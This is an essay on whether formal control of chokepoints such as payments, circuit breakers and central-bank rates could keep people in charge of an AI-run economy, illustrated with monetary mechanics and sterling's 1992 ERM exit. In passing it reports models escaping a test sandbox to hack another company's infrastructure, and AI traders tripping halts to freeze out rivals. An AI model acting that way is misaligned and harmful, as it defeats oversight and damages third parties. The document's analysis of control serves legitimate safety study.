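# When markets overpower central banks, and what this implies for human control of an AI-run financial system

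## What a central bank controls, and why it serves as a test of human control

Chokepoint authority means controlling a system by holding one point that its activity must pass through, without running the rest. An officer at the only pass into a valley can decide which goods get in without knowing how to farm or weave. Some writing about artificial intelligence (AI) proposes this as a way to keep people in charge of an economy that AI systems run. People would no longer make the trades or set the prices, and might not understand most of the decisions. They would control a few points, such as payments, licences or the power to halt a market, and use them to stop or steer everything else.

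Central banks offer a test of that proposal. A central bank is a small public institution that uses its formal control over a country's money to steer markets far larger than itself. Some central banks have managed this for decades, while others have failed, publicly and at great expense, even though they still had all their legal powers.

### The chokepoint proposal

The version closest to finance concerns payments. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025) appeared on a blog where Bank of England employees give their own views, not the Bank's policy. Denton, a member of the Bank's payments staff, wrote about AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by taking actions without a person approving each one. Such a system may run across many cloud services and several countries, so nobody can stop it by shutting it down in one place. Many proposals for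 governing AI act earlier, on the advanced chips that developers need for training. Denton wanted a control that still works after release, and he proposed restricting access to finance. An agent that can pay can hire people, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise. Without access to finance, he argued, it cannot act at a meaningful scale, "at least within today's global economic system".

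Payments suit the purpose because they are easy to count and most of them pass through a small number of firms that can see and refuse them. Denton drew here on Farrell and Newman, two scholars of international political economy, who showed that global networks tend to concentrate around a few nodes. Whoever has authority over a node can watch and block what passes through it. Governments already use both powers to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering, and even imperfect enforcement creates real obstacles. For AI agents, Denton suggested requiring registration of the wallets they control, capping the value or number of their payments, and preparing powers in advance to deny them service in high-risk situations. Cutting an agent off from Visa, Stripe or SWIFT (the network banks use to send one another payment messages) would then amount to a kill switch. Officials could loosen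 these rules later if the fears proved overstated.

Other writers would place the chokepoint elsewhere. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents deal with one another. These automatic rules would slow or halt activity when measures of risk cross a threshold, starting with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular fast-moving agents. They could escalate to a pause on all non-essential agent activity. Law is the broadest chokepoint. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers worries about an AI-dominated economy partly by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate, and could use it to forbid AI operations in critical sectors.

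All of these proposals take for granted that whoever has the right to close the point can also change what happens by closing it.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to decide. Effective control is the ability to make the decision change what happens. The British monarch shows how far apart they can drift: ministers and courts act in the King's name every day, and he decides almost nothing that they do. (The monarchy did not lose its power by quiet drift alone. A civil war and a revolution came first.)

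*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect the same separation in an economy full of AI. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace people in them, without any sudden takeover. The argument requires only that machines outcompete people in almost every role, including decision-making, so that one organisation after another has good reason to replace them. It does not require an AI system that seeks power. Institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to respond to them. People can keep their offices, votes and property titles throughout this process while gradually losing the influence that used to come with them.

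People can lose control of an AI system by coming to depend on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps both legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but finds intervention harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. On this account, what matters is whether people could take the work back in practice, whatever their formal rights. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know the job and rehearsed handovers all make that easier, so the loss of control is not inevitable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "Hollow Economy" for a state in which measured activity booms while people lose control. People state what they want, machines carry it out, and a small, overstretched group of people is accountable for the results. Using AI to check AI does not fix this, because an auditor that shares the agent's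 assumptions will tend to miss the same errors.

Not everyone accepts these arguments about a possible future. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, grants that people would do almost none of the work or decision-making but argues that they would not lose control as a result. The argument depends on alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably act on the goals people intend for them. People would then still own the capital and collect its income, governments could tax whatever AI systems earned, and high officials would have truthful advisers to warn them of trouble. The notes consider it much more likely that power would be concentrated in a few people than that everyone would be disempowered, and add that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and respond.

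That last point probably matters most for finance. Time helps only if people can still withdraw when the warning arrives, and dependence makes withdrawal harder in the meantime. The experience of central banks helps show what formal power achieves without alignment, because currency traders have never shared a central bank's goals. They follow its lead unless betting against it pays better. This experience cannot settle whether AI systems will be aligned.

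### What a central bank can create and what it cannot

The Bank of England's *How is the Bank of England independent of the Government?* (2020) defines a central bank as a financial institution whose job is to support the economy of a country or group of countries. It does not hold accounts for the public or lend to them. It issues banknotes, processes electronic payments, watches for risks in the financial system and sets the official interest rate. The British government owns the Bank, appoints its senior policymakers and gives it an inflation target of 2%. Since May 1997 the Bank has chosen the interest rate it thinks will meet the target. A committee votes on the rate eight times a year. When it changes the rate, it usually does so by a quarter of a percentage point, according to the Bank's *Inflation and interest rates FAQs*, though it has sometimes moved the rate by two or three times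 as much.

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that the central bank sets. In Britain it is called Bank Rate, and the Bank of England's *Monetary policy* page describes it as the interest the Bank pays on overnight deposits from commercial banks and other eligible firms. Banks also use these deposits to pay one another. Economists call them settlement balances, and only the central bank can create them. A commercial bank that can earn Bank Rate overnight at no risk has little reason to lend for less, so a change in the rate soon affects savers and borrowers, including people with mortgages.

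A central bank committee adjusts only one overnight rate, yet it can influence a whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium at Jackson Hole, says the central bank does this through the market. It makes known how it will set short-term rates as conditions change. Investors combine this with what they already know, and their trading moves long-term interest rates and the prices of risky assets. Households and firms respond to those changes. Sometimes prices move before the committee acts. Mervyn King, when he was governor of the Bank of England, compared this to the footballer Diego Maradona, who once ran almost straight past a line of defenders because they kept moving to where they expected him to turn, and Brunnermeier uses the same comparison.

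A small staff can therefore have a large effect, but that effect depends on how other people respond. If investors stop believing that the central bank will do as it has announced, the committee still controls the overnight rate but loses much of its influence over everything else.

A central bank can create its own country's money by a bookkeeping entry and use it to lend to banks or buy government bonds. It cannot run out of this money, but how much it can create is limited by the damage that too much money can do, above all through inflation. It can also buy its country's currency with foreign reserves, which are assets held in foreign currencies. It cannot create these reserves, so it must already have them or borrow them.

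The difference matters most when a country has a peg, a promise to hold its currency at, or within a band around, a stated exchange rate. Suppose a country's central bank promises two crowns to the dollar and holds reserves of $50 billion. When investors want crowns, the central bank can create them and take in dollars for as long as it is willing to. When investors sell crowns, it must give them one dollar for every two crowns, so its reserves run out after it has bought 100 billion crowns. Economists use the term intervention for official buying or selling meant to move or hold a price. The central bank can also raise its policy rate to make crowns more attractive to hold, but this raises costs for borrowers at home. Britain ran into both difficulties on 16 September 1992, the day sterling left the Exchange Rate Mechanism, the European arrangement that kept member currencies within bands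 against one another.

Brunnermeier writes that monetary policy is usually a game of coordination in which the central bank and the market both gain, but that it can turn adversarial when the central bank commits its balance sheet to defending a price. His classic example is a speculative attack on a currency peg. Years of smooth cooperation are therefore weak evidence about what an authority could do against counterparties who profit from its defeat.

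### A comparison, because AI systems do not run finance today

AI does not run the present financial system, though software does much of the trading. Brunnermeier notes that algorithmic market makers, programs that stand ready to buy and sell, supply the bulk of market liquidity. But he presents markets dominated by AI agents that people cannot understand as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and says the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that economic infrastructure still assumes its users are people and companies. Denton reported in 2025 that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had announced plans to build payments into the work of AI agents. His example of an agent exceeding its authority was a journalist's AI assistant that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first.

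The argument from central banks is therefore a comparison. Their history can show when a legal right over a chokepoint has let a central bank control a market of human traders and when it has not, but it contains no observations of AI systems running a market.

### Five questions

Whether formal control over a chokepoint is also effective control depends on the answers to five questions. These are separate because an authority may have unlimited means but be unwilling to use them, or may have both the means and the will but act too late.

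1. Can the authority supply what the market demands? For a central bank the answer changes with the thing in demand, since it can create its own money and cannot create dollars. If officials switched off AI traders, the scarce thing would be somebody else to trade with. Brunnermeier doubts that human traders could replace algorithmic liquidity, and for that reason calls the kill switch partly an illusion. He thinks a separate market, kept for people, would make it more credible.

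2. Can it bear the cost of using its power? High interest rates in defence of a peg fall on borrowers at home. A sudden halt to AI trading would cut off hedges (positions that protect their holders against losses) halfway through and set off demands for more collateral. The more an economy depends on a system, the more it costs to stop, and a threat that everyone knows to be ruinous may not frighten anyone.

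3. Can another body compel it? Parliament gave the Bank of England its goals and could rewrite them. A government with heavy debts has an interest in low rates, whatever inflation is doing. Pressure can come from markets too: a financial system may grow so fragile that the central bank dare not raise rates for fear of breaking it.

4. Can activity go around it? Denton concedes that AI agents could hold cryptocurrency and pay one another outside the banks. His answer is that they would still have to change it into ordinary money to buy most things, and that even decentralised networks tend to grow hubs that officials can watch. How well a barrier holds against a capable agent is a further matter. Brunnermeier cites OpenAI's report of July 2026 that its models, during a test of their hacking ability, used an unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, which was meant to stay blocked,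 and broke into part of the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals for that test, so it says little about how often such a thing would happen in ordinary use.

5. Can it act in time? A committee that meets eight times a year can call an extra meeting, but people still have to notice the trouble, agree on what it is and decide. The circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* avoid the delay by acting automatically, which moves the human decision back to the day when somebody wrote the rule. A rule fixed in advance is also one that traders can study, and Brunnermeier expects AI traders to learn to trip a halt on purpose when it would freeze out their rivals.

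## How a small institution sets the price of money, and how payments can go around it

When a customer of Ash Bank pays 100 crowns to a customer of Birch Bank, Ash reduces its customer's balance and Birch increases its own customer's. Birch now owes its customer 100 crowns more, so it wants something of equal value from Ash. In most countries, Ash pays from its settlement balance at the central bank. Many payment systems first cancel out payments going in opposite directions, so the sums banks transfer to each other can be much smaller than the total their customers paid.

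If Ash runs short, it can borrow balances from Birch, but lending between banks only moves existing balances around. Payments must pass through the central bank, and only it can supply more balances when the banks together need more than exist.

The central bank sets a price for overnight loans between banks with two standing facilities, which are offers to lend or take deposits on preset terms without a new decision each time. Suppose it lends overnight at 4.25% a year and pays 3.75% on deposits. At the end of the day one bank, Ash, is 200 million crowns short and another, Birch, has 200 million to spare. Borrowing from the central bank would cost Ash 23,288 crowns for the night, and depositing the money there would earn Birch 20,548. Birch will not lend for less than 3.75% and Ash will not pay more than 4.25%, but any rate in between leaves both better off than dealing with the central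 bank. At 4%, Ash pays Birch 21,918 crowns, and each gains 1,370.

Now the committee raises both rates by a quarter of a point. Birch can earn 4% by leaving its money at the central bank, so it has no reason to lend at yesterday's rate, and the two banks settle on a rate nearer 4.25%. The market rate has risen even though the central bank has not added or removed any money.

In practice, the market rate can move outside this band. Banks must pledge collateral to borrow from the central bank, and some will pay more elsewhere to avoid looking desperate. Lenders without an account at the central bank may accept less than the deposit rate. When balances are scarce, the market rate sits near the top of the band, and when they are plentiful it sits near the bottom, because few banks need to borrow. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, now works with plentiful balances,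 largely because it paid for its bond purchases by creating them. A market note reposted in Metals Mine's *Rates Spark* put them at around $3 trillion. The Fed therefore steers the market rate mainly through the interest it pays on this large stock of balances, so the older account of a tiny balance moving a vast market no longer fits the United States.

### From the overnight rate to a mortgage

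Few households borrow overnight, and the interest rates that matter to them run for years. *Understanding long term interest rates movements over the austerity period and today* (Wren-Lewis, 2026) explains that the central bank usually influences these rates through arbitrage. A saver can buy a five-year bond or keep the money in an account whose rate varies. Bond prices move until lenders are indifferent between the two, which ties the five-year rate to what people expect the central bank to do over those five years. If investors expect a policy rate of 4% this year and 5% next year, a two-year loan should cost about 4.5% a year. On top of that, lenders want a higher rate for tying up their money and for the risk that their forecast is wrong.

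Investors therefore have to guess at future policy. Most central banks aim at an inflation target, and spending depends mainly on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. The natural rate, or r*, is the real rate that would match demand to supply and keep inflation steady. Nobody can observe it, and Wren-Lewis notes that it seems to vary a lot, judging by historical data.

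Because long rates depend on expectations, a central banker's remark can move them. On 3 September 2026 Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, argued for holding rates steady if inflation kept cooling. Bond yields dipped around the world, according to Semafor's *US Fed Governor Waller floats September rate hold* (2026), and the market odds of a rate rise that month fell to 50%. The Fed changed no rates that day, and it raised them later that month anyway. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, had said in July that markets had "done quite a bit" already. Levin (2026) objects to relying on markets in this way, arguing in *Rising bond yields are no excuse for central bank inertia* that market rates are a poor substitute for tighter policy. The objection is strong where yields have risen because investors expect the Fed to act, since yields may fall back if it does not.

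Being able to set the price of money also doesn't mean a central bank can control inflation. Social Europe's *The ECB's Costly Illusion* argues that fuel prices drove the inflation of 2021–23 and its fall, and that rate rises came too late to matter. The European Central Bank (ECB) raised its rate from -0.5% to zero in July 2022, when inflation had reached 8.9%, and most estimates suggest that a rise takes 1.5 to two years to affect prices. This timing makes it hard to credit the ECB with the whole fall. But the article counts the delay from the day of the rate change, and borrowing costs can start to rise earlier, once investors expect the change.

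### An army with only a signal corps

In 1999 the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman, in *The Future of Monetary Policy*, questioned whether this arrangement would last. He traced a central bank's influence to its monopoly over the supply of bank reserves, which include settlement balances, and saw three trends that could make the monopoly irrelevant. People might need less money issued by banks, more credit might come from nonbank lenders that don't need reserves to make loans, and banks might clear payments among themselves on private books. The paper's full title asks whether the central bank would become an army with only a signal corps, able to announce the interest rates it wanted but unable to bring them about.

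Woodford (2000), in *Monetary Policy in a World Without Money*, replied to Friedman that a central bank could still control a short-term interest rate even if people and banks stopped using its money for transactions altogether. It could do this through a "channel", the band between a lending rate and a deposit rate described above. If Birch no longer needed balances to make payments, it would still have no reason to lend crowns at 3% while the central bank offered it 3.75%.

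Woodford pointed to Canada, which had abolished legal reserve requirements, the rules that force banks to hold central-bank balances, without giving up effective control. This shows that a central bank can manage without legal compulsion, though it may still need its place in the payment system, because Canadian banks went on settling with one another at the Bank of Canada.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who had spent many years at the Bank of England, gave a different answer in 2000. A central bank can trade at a loss for as long as it takes to impose its rate, because it does not need to make a profit and the government backs it. If it pays 3.75% on a billion crowns of deposits and earns 3% on the assets behind them, it loses 7.5 million crowns a year. A private rival, such as a clearing house, would eventually fail on those terms.

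However, somebody has to bear the loss. Social Europe puts the interest that euro-area banks received on their reserves between 2023 and May 2026 at €332.64 billion and calls it a subsidy to banks. That figure does not subtract the income that the ECB and the national central banks earned on their assets, but it is large enough for a parliament to notice. Goodhart's argument shows that the central bank has the means to set interest rates, but whether its government will accept the cost is a political matter.

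Friedman did not think these replies were enough. In *Decoupling at the Margin* (2000), he went back to the usual explanations of why central-bank operations matter. In one, banks must hold reserves to create money, and they can supply the credit the public needs only by creating money. In another, a bank needs more settlement balances as its business grows. Each explanation connects the central bank's own transactions to what households and firms do. Without such a connection, the central bank might set a rate that mattered to nobody outside a small market.

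A small balance can move a vast market only if three conditions hold. First, people must write contracts in the unit the central bank issues. Hall and Reis show in a theoretical model that a central bank can steer the price level by setting the return on its own deposits, and that the result extends to any asset it issues, provided that the asset is the monetary unit and the central bank sets its return. A loan of crowns then competes with a safe deposit of crowns, however few of those deposits exist. Second, somebody must be able to deal in both markets. If Ash and Birch can move money freely between the central bank and the mortgage market, they can profit from a gap between the two rates. If rules or a shortage of capital keep them out of one market, the gap can persist. Third, the central bank must be ready to deal at its posted rates in whatever amount banks want, or they will not treat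 those rates as binding.

Under these conditions, Woodford's argument is more convincing than Friedman's as long as people keep writing contracts in the central bank's currency. Friedman's concern about private clearing is weaker than it looks, because a private clearing house that kept its books in crowns would still have to compete with the central bank's deposit rate. Woodford argued that better financial markets would tighten the link between the policy rate and other rates. But he also thought that managing expectations would matter more as information improved, and on this point he and Friedman disagree less than they appear to. Much of the central bank's effect on long rates does come from signals, which people heed because the central bank can set tomorrow's overnight rate.

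A central bank's signals do not have to be promises. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), its chair, Warsh, outlined his remarks and joked that his audience should not call the outline forward guidance, the practice of announcing in advance where rates are likely to go. According to Benigno's *Warsh’s Reaction-Function Guidance*, investors adjusted to Warsh by working out how the Fed would respond to each new piece of data. Benigno's measure of the two-year real rate jumped by 0.22 percentage points on 17 June 2026. He cautions that his study period is short and that fiscal risk or stronger growth may have contributed.

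### How far the influence reaches

*Monetary policy along the yield curve* (Beaudry, Cavallino and Willems, 2026) presents evidence that central banks influence real interest rates for much longer than standard theory predicts. In that theory, a central bank has little influence over real rates many years ahead, because productivity, demographics and the demand for safe assets determine them and monetary policy follows.

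The study used monthly American data from 1993 to 2019 and a statistical model of growth, inflation, the Fed's policy rate, an index of sentiment and a forward real rate, which is the five-year real yield that investors expect five years from now. In the model, growth and inflation went up after an unexpected rise in sentiment, and the Fed raised its rate by about a quarter of a percentage point at the peak. Sentiment, growth and inflation returned to trend within two to three years, but the forward real rate was still significantly higher after five years.

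Beaudry and colleagues report that the shock had no lasting effect on growth. This is evidence against the explanation that the optimists were right and the economy had permanently improved, which would have raised r* without any help from the Fed. They got similar results when they controlled for unemployment and when they used a published estimate of r* instead of the forward rate. Still, a forward rate also includes compensation for risk, so it is an imperfect measure of what investors expect.

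Their explanation is that a central bank can hold real rates at the wrong level for years without noticing. They write the effect of interest rates on demand as

ŷₜ = −Eₜ Σⱼ ψⱼ (rₜ₊₁₊ⱼ − r*),

where ŷ is the percentage by which output departs from its natural level, r is the real interest rate, and each ψ measures how strongly an expected gap between r and r* at a given future date affects demand today. If a fraction ρ of the gap survives from one period to the next, the total effect is Ψ(ρ) = Σⱼ ψⱼρʲ. A permanent gap corresponds to ρ = 1. In most standard models Ψ(1) is large, so a lasting mistake would soon show up as inflation or deflation. If Ψ(1) is close to zero, it would not.

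Beaudry and colleagues think the effect on spending may be small because people save for retirement. A worker who wants an income of 20,000 crowns a year from her savings without touching the capital needs 500,000 crowns at a real return of 4%, and a million at 2%. Lower rates make the assets she already owns more valuable, which encourages spending, but they also give her a reason to save more. The two effects can roughly cancel if households are not very willing to shift spending between years in response to interest rates, as Beaudry and colleagues say the evidence strongly indicates. The central bank's belief about r* can then be partly self-fulfilling.

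This would be influence without much control. The committee would be moving long-term real rates while believing that it was only following them.

Hillenbrand, cited by Beaudry and colleagues, found that nearly all of the fall in long-term American interest rates since 1980 happened in short periods around the Fed's policy meetings.

A share of a net change can mislead, though. Suppose yields fall by 5 points inside the windows, but fall by 30 and rise by 29 outside them. The windows then account for five-sixths of the net fall, although most of the movement happened outside them. It also matters whether researchers choose their windows before or after seeing when yields moved.

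Yields also respond to news that does not come from the Fed. The two-year Treasury yield fell by 0.26 percentage points after a weak US jobs report on 2 August 2024, according to the Bank for International Settlements study *Markets' increasing response to labour market conditions in the United States*. Investors were probably forecasting the Fed's response, but the Fed had done nothing that morning. Even on the day of a Fed speech, yields may move for other reasons. On one day of heavy selling in September 2026, described in National Memo's *Bad News*, a strong business survey was followed by a Fed governor's speech and then a poorly received auction of government bonds. The total rise in yields that day does not show how much each event contributed.

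*Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn’t Speak* (Miranda-Agrippino and Williams, 2026) describes two ways to interpret even a surprise from the Fed itself. Investors may infer that the Fed knows something about the economy, or they may revise their view of how the Fed reacts to news they already had. They change their view of the Fed's own behaviour only in the second case.

Many estimates of r* in the United States have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*. The rise alone does not show whether the economy or policy changed, since Beaudry and colleagues found that a published estimate of r* moves in the same direction as the Fed's policy. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, describes another way policy could matter. People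 form long-run expectations from the inflation they have lived through, and the central bank's response to inflation then carries over into long-term real rates.

Economists also disagree about what caused the bond sell-off of 2026. Rangvid (2026), in *Why are yields rising?*, mainly blames the extra return that investors demand because of deficits and debt, while Krugman, in *Who Dropped the Bonds?*, gives the largest role to borrowing for the AI boom. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, warned against inferring r* from long-term yields. Bentzien, in *Lane*, reports that Lane compared the problem to a hall of mirrors, because the central bank looks to the market for information but partly sees the market's assumptions about the central bank.

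### Payments that go around the central bank

A central bank's position gives it several powers that are easy to confuse. It sets the price of its currency, and it can lend that currency in a shortage. Officials can also watch payments, and block some of them, through the banks that settle at the central bank. Denton's proposal for AI agents depends on this last power. A payment can escape one of these powers and still be subject to another.

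Offshore dollars are the oldest large example. A bank in London can accept a $10 million deposit and lend most of it to a company in Singapore without approval from any American authority. This market grew from the 1950s onwards, partly because American rules capped the interest that banks at home could pay. The Fed does not set the volume of these deposits, and it sees less of this lending than of lending at home.

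The Fed still influences interest rates on dollars held offshore. A depositor who can earn 4% in New York will want about as much in London, so offshore rates follow American ones. A London bank usually pays other banks in dollars through an account with a bank in the United States, so most large payments settle indirectly on the Fed's books. The Bank of England cannot create dollars for offshore banks that run short. In 2008 and 2020, the Fed lent dollars to foreign central banks, which lent them to banks in their own countries.

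Ecuador adopted the US dollar in 2000, and El Salvador did the same in 2001. Their authorities can still supervise banks, require them to hold liquid assets and block payments within the country, but they can no longer set a policy rate or create money in a crisis. Woodford's argument does not apply to them, because it depends on people writing contracts in the central bank's own unit. Much of the monetary control over Ecuador's economy has moved to the Fed, which sets rates for American conditions.

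Many countries are partway there. People may pay taxes and buy bread in the local currency but save, borrow and price houses in dollars. A rise in the local policy rate then affects only part of the economy. A fall in the currency can also do harm, because a family that earns crowns and owes dollars then owes more in crowns. The central bank may keep all its legal powers while they affect a shrinking share of the economy.

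Stablecoins are privately issued tokens pegged to a currency, most often the dollar. A buyer pays the issuer $100 for 100 tokens and can send them to anyone with a digital wallet. The transfer changes an entry on a blockchain, a shared electronic ledger, without changing any bank's settlement balance, so banks can't inspect or refuse the payment. The largest issuers can freeze tokens in a particular wallet. This gives private companies some of the power to block payments, but officials who want to use it must find the issuer and persuade or compel it to act.

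The Fed keeps more of its control over the price of money. A stablecoin issuer promises to redeem its tokens for dollars and normally backs them with bank deposits and short-term government debt, whose returns follow the policy rate. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires assets of this kind behind regulated stablecoins and forbids issuers to pay interest to holders. A rise in the policy rate therefore makes stablecoins less attractive relative to accounts that pay interest.

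The dependence became visible in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC, one of the largest stablecoins. The token, which should have been worth a dollar, fell below 90 cents. It recovered after the American authorities promised to protect all the bank's depositors. People could trade USDC all weekend without using a bank, but its price depended on how officials would handle the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

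A central bank outside the United States has more to lose. Its citizens once needed a dollar account or dollar banknotes to abandon the local currency, but now they may need only a phone. If they save and make daily payments in dollar tokens, their central bank loses influence over the price of money and can no longer see who is paying whom. It can still supervise the firms that exchange tokens for local currency, but those firms matter less as more shops and employers use the tokens directly.

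## Sterling's exit from the Exchange Rate Mechanism, 16 September 1992

A central bank can lose control of its currency's exchange rate while payments still pass through its books as usual. This happened in Britain on 16 September 1992, later known as Black Wednesday, although the government kept all its legal powers throughout the day. The Bank of England sold about $22 billion of foreign reserves in a few hours and the government announced two interest rate rises, but the pound still fell below the minimum exchange rate that Britain had promised to defend.

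In *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, the economic historian Alain Naef reconstructs the day from the Bank of England's archives. His main sources are the daily reports of the Bank's currency dealers and a note that William Allen, who ran the intervention, wrote from memory four days later.

### Why Britain joined, and why German interest rates mattered

Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) on 8 October 1990. It promised to keep the pound within 6% of a central rate of 2.95 German marks (DM), which put the floor at DM2.7780. Naef says Margaret Thatcher's government joined to bring down inflation, not out of enthusiasm for Europe. With the pound tied to the mark, Britain would have to keep interest rates high enough to stop the pound falling, even if voters disliked them.

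The commitment was shaky from the start. Thatcher made a cut of one percentage point in interest rates a condition of joining, according to Treasury papers described in Brown's *Wednesday 16 September 1992* (2005). The Bank of England strongly opposed cutting rates at the moment of entry (OMFIF, *Six lessons from Black Wednesday for today's central bankers*, 2022).

For eighteen months membership seemed to work. British interest rates came down from 15% to 10%, and inflation fell. Meanwhile, heavy government spending in Germany after reunification in 1990 pushed up demand and prices there. The Bundesbank, the German central bank, responded by raising interest rates. Other ERM countries could not hold their rates far below German ones without investors moving their money into marks, but Britain was in a recession and needed lower rates.

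Falling inflation made the problem worse. A borrower who pays 10% when inflation is 7% pays a real interest rate of 3%. If inflation drops to 4% and the peg keeps the borrower's rate at 10%, the real rate doubles to 6%. Most British mortgages had variable rates, so any increase in interest rates would quickly reach homeowners, a group the Conservative government had courted.

The weak dollar added to the strain. As American interest rates fell, investors moved from dollars into marks, which pushed up the mark against other European currencies. Eichengreen and Naef (2021), in *Imported or Home Grown?*, estimate that a fall in the dollar from DM1.60 to DM1.40 put four times as much pressure on ERM currencies as a one-percentage-point rise in the Bundesbank's interest rate. On 2 September 1992 the pound had to trade above $2, its highest level for more than a decade, to stay inside its band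 against the mark.

### From the Danish vote to the evening of 15 September

On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the path to a single European currency. Governments had been able to defend painfully high interest rates as necessary for joining that currency, but now it might never exist. France then called its own referendum for 20 September. When polls began to show that the French might vote no, traders came to expect exchange rates to change by the date of the vote.

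The Italian lira came under the most pressure. Britain prepared too, announcing on 3 September that it would borrow foreign currency worth 10 billion ECU (a unit based on a basket of European currencies) to support the pound. European finance ministers and central bankers met in Bath over the next two days, and Norman Lamont, Britain's finance minister, pressed the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, to cut German rates. Schlesinger said only that he saw no immediate need to raise them. Lamont described this to the press as a firm promise. A few days later, at a meeting in Basel, Schlesinger told his fellow central bankers that the Bundesbank had made no such agreement. He also spoke there with George Soros, an American hedge fund manager, who came away convinced that the lira and the pound would soon fall.

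When two currencies reached the edge of their band, the ERM's rules required both central banks to intervene. The Bundesbank could create as many marks as it liked, so in principle it could support a weak currency without limit. But creating marks to buy lire made it harder to control inflation in Germany. In 1978 the Bundesbank's president, Otmar Emminger, had written to the West German government to secure an understanding that the bank could stop intervening if its purchases endangered price stability. The Bundesbank spent more than $4 billion supporting the lira on 3 and 4 September 1992 alone. On 12 September, it and the German finance ministry invoked the Emminger letter and agreed that the bank would buy no more lire.

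Italy had to devalue the lira. On 13 September European officials announced that it would fall by 3.5% and the other ERM currencies would rise by 3.5%, a devaluation of about 7%. No other country devalued. The Bundesbank cut one official rate by half a percentage point and another by a quarter, less than some traders had hoped. The *Financial Times* reported that the Bundesbank had given in to outside pressure.

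On Tuesday 15 September the pound closed in London at DM2.7812, about a third of a pfennig above its floor. Schlesinger had told journalists from *Handelsblatt* and the *Wall Street Journal* that a wider realignment would have been more effective and that he could not rule out further pressure. A summary of his remarks was on the news wires by 8 pm. The Bundesbank told the Bank of England that the story was "unauthorised", though Schlesinger later wrote that he could not deny what he had said. Overnight, traders in New York and Tokyo pushed the pound below its floor.

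### The day by the clock

At 6.45 on Tuesday evening, the Bank's governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, had met Lamont at the Treasury. They agreed that the Bank would buy pounds openly in the morning and that interest rates would go up if this failed, according to The Independent's *The Sterling Crisis*. The government still set interest rates.

The Bank usually intervened in secret, but on Wednesday it wanted traders to see it buying. It bought £325 million between 8 and 8.30 am and another £300 million soon afterwards. By 9 am it had spent over £1 billion, about 8% of its total for the day. Lamont telephoned the prime minister, John Major, at 8.50 to propose a rate rise, but Major was "not keen", Brown reports. No rate change was announced at 9.45, the usual time.

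During the morning the pound reached its floor, and the Bank of England then had to buy every pound offered at that price. The Bundesbank and the Bank of France also bought pounds, but with Britain's money. They hid this from the press so that traders would think the two banks were risking their own money.

At 11 am the government announced that the Bank's minimum lending rate would rise from 10% to 12%. Lamont watched a screen in his outer office, and the pound did not move. He later said he knew then that "the game was up". He wanted to leave the ERM, which the Bank had also advised. Major instead called in three senior ministers, and together they agreed to try a rise to 15%.

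The government announced the rise to 15% at 2.15 pm, to take effect the next day. The Bank's purchases of sterling slowed, but the pound stayed on its floor. London share prices, which had dropped after the morning's announcement, rallied, even though such a rise in a recession should have been terrible for companies. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992) explains that investors now expected a devaluation, which would let rates fall.

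The Bank's purchases also made pounds scarce. Traders who had sold pounds to the Bank would have to deliver them on Thursday and Friday, and the payments would drain the banks' settlement balances. By Wednesday afternoon, borrowers were agreeing to annual interest rates of 100% for overnight money on Thursday and 180% for the weekend. These rates made selling pounds expensive, but too late to save the peg.

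Leaving the ERM also took time. Britain wanted its partners to suspend the whole system for a while, but the French government needed it intact for its referendum on Sunday, and the Bundesbank insisted that central banks keep intervening as the rules required. At 4 pm, when the ERM's trading day ended, Britain told the other central banks that it was leaving temporarily. Just after 7.30 pm Lamont told the public and cancelled the rise in interest rates to 15%. According to the Bank's account, devaluing within the ERM was not realistic because nobody could work out a sustainable new rate before the French vote. By 30 September the pound was worth about DM2.51, nearly 10% below its old floor.

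### What the pressure index measured

The price of a pegged currency can look calm because the central bank is working hard to hold it. Economists therefore use an index of exchange market pressure that also counts the effort. Eichengreen and Naef built one for each day from 1986 to 1995 using confidential records that European central banks had shared with one another. It amounts to

EMP = z(fall in the currency) + z(interest rate relative to Germany's) + z(reserves sold),

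where z(x) = (x − μ)/σ. Here μ is the average of each item over the period and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. If a central bank sells reserves on a scale 20 standard deviations above average, while the other two items are each one standard deviation above theirs, the index reads 22.

The index for sterling stood at 1.5 on Monday 14 September and 2.5 on Tuesday, both lower than on 25 August. Tuesday's figures for Spain and Italy were higher, at 11.7 and 8.3. On Wednesday the British index reached 49.7, the highest for any of the twelve currencies in about 3,200 trading days. On 8 September the Bank's dealers had described sterling as "uncomfortable but not under great pressure". Naef concludes that the crisis took everyone by surprise.

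The index cannot fully support that conclusion. It measures what central banks have done and how prices have moved, so it misses sales that traders are planning but have not yet made. Most of Wednesday's reading came from the Bank's own purchases, and it would have been much lower if the government had given up at 9 am. On Thursday the index fell to 0.2 because the Bank had stopped intervening, not because anyone had regained confidence in the old rate. There were also warnings outside the index. In late August the pound was little more than a pfennig above its floor, and the government would probably not have arranged to borrow 10 billion ECU unless it expected trouble soon.

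### What the defence cost

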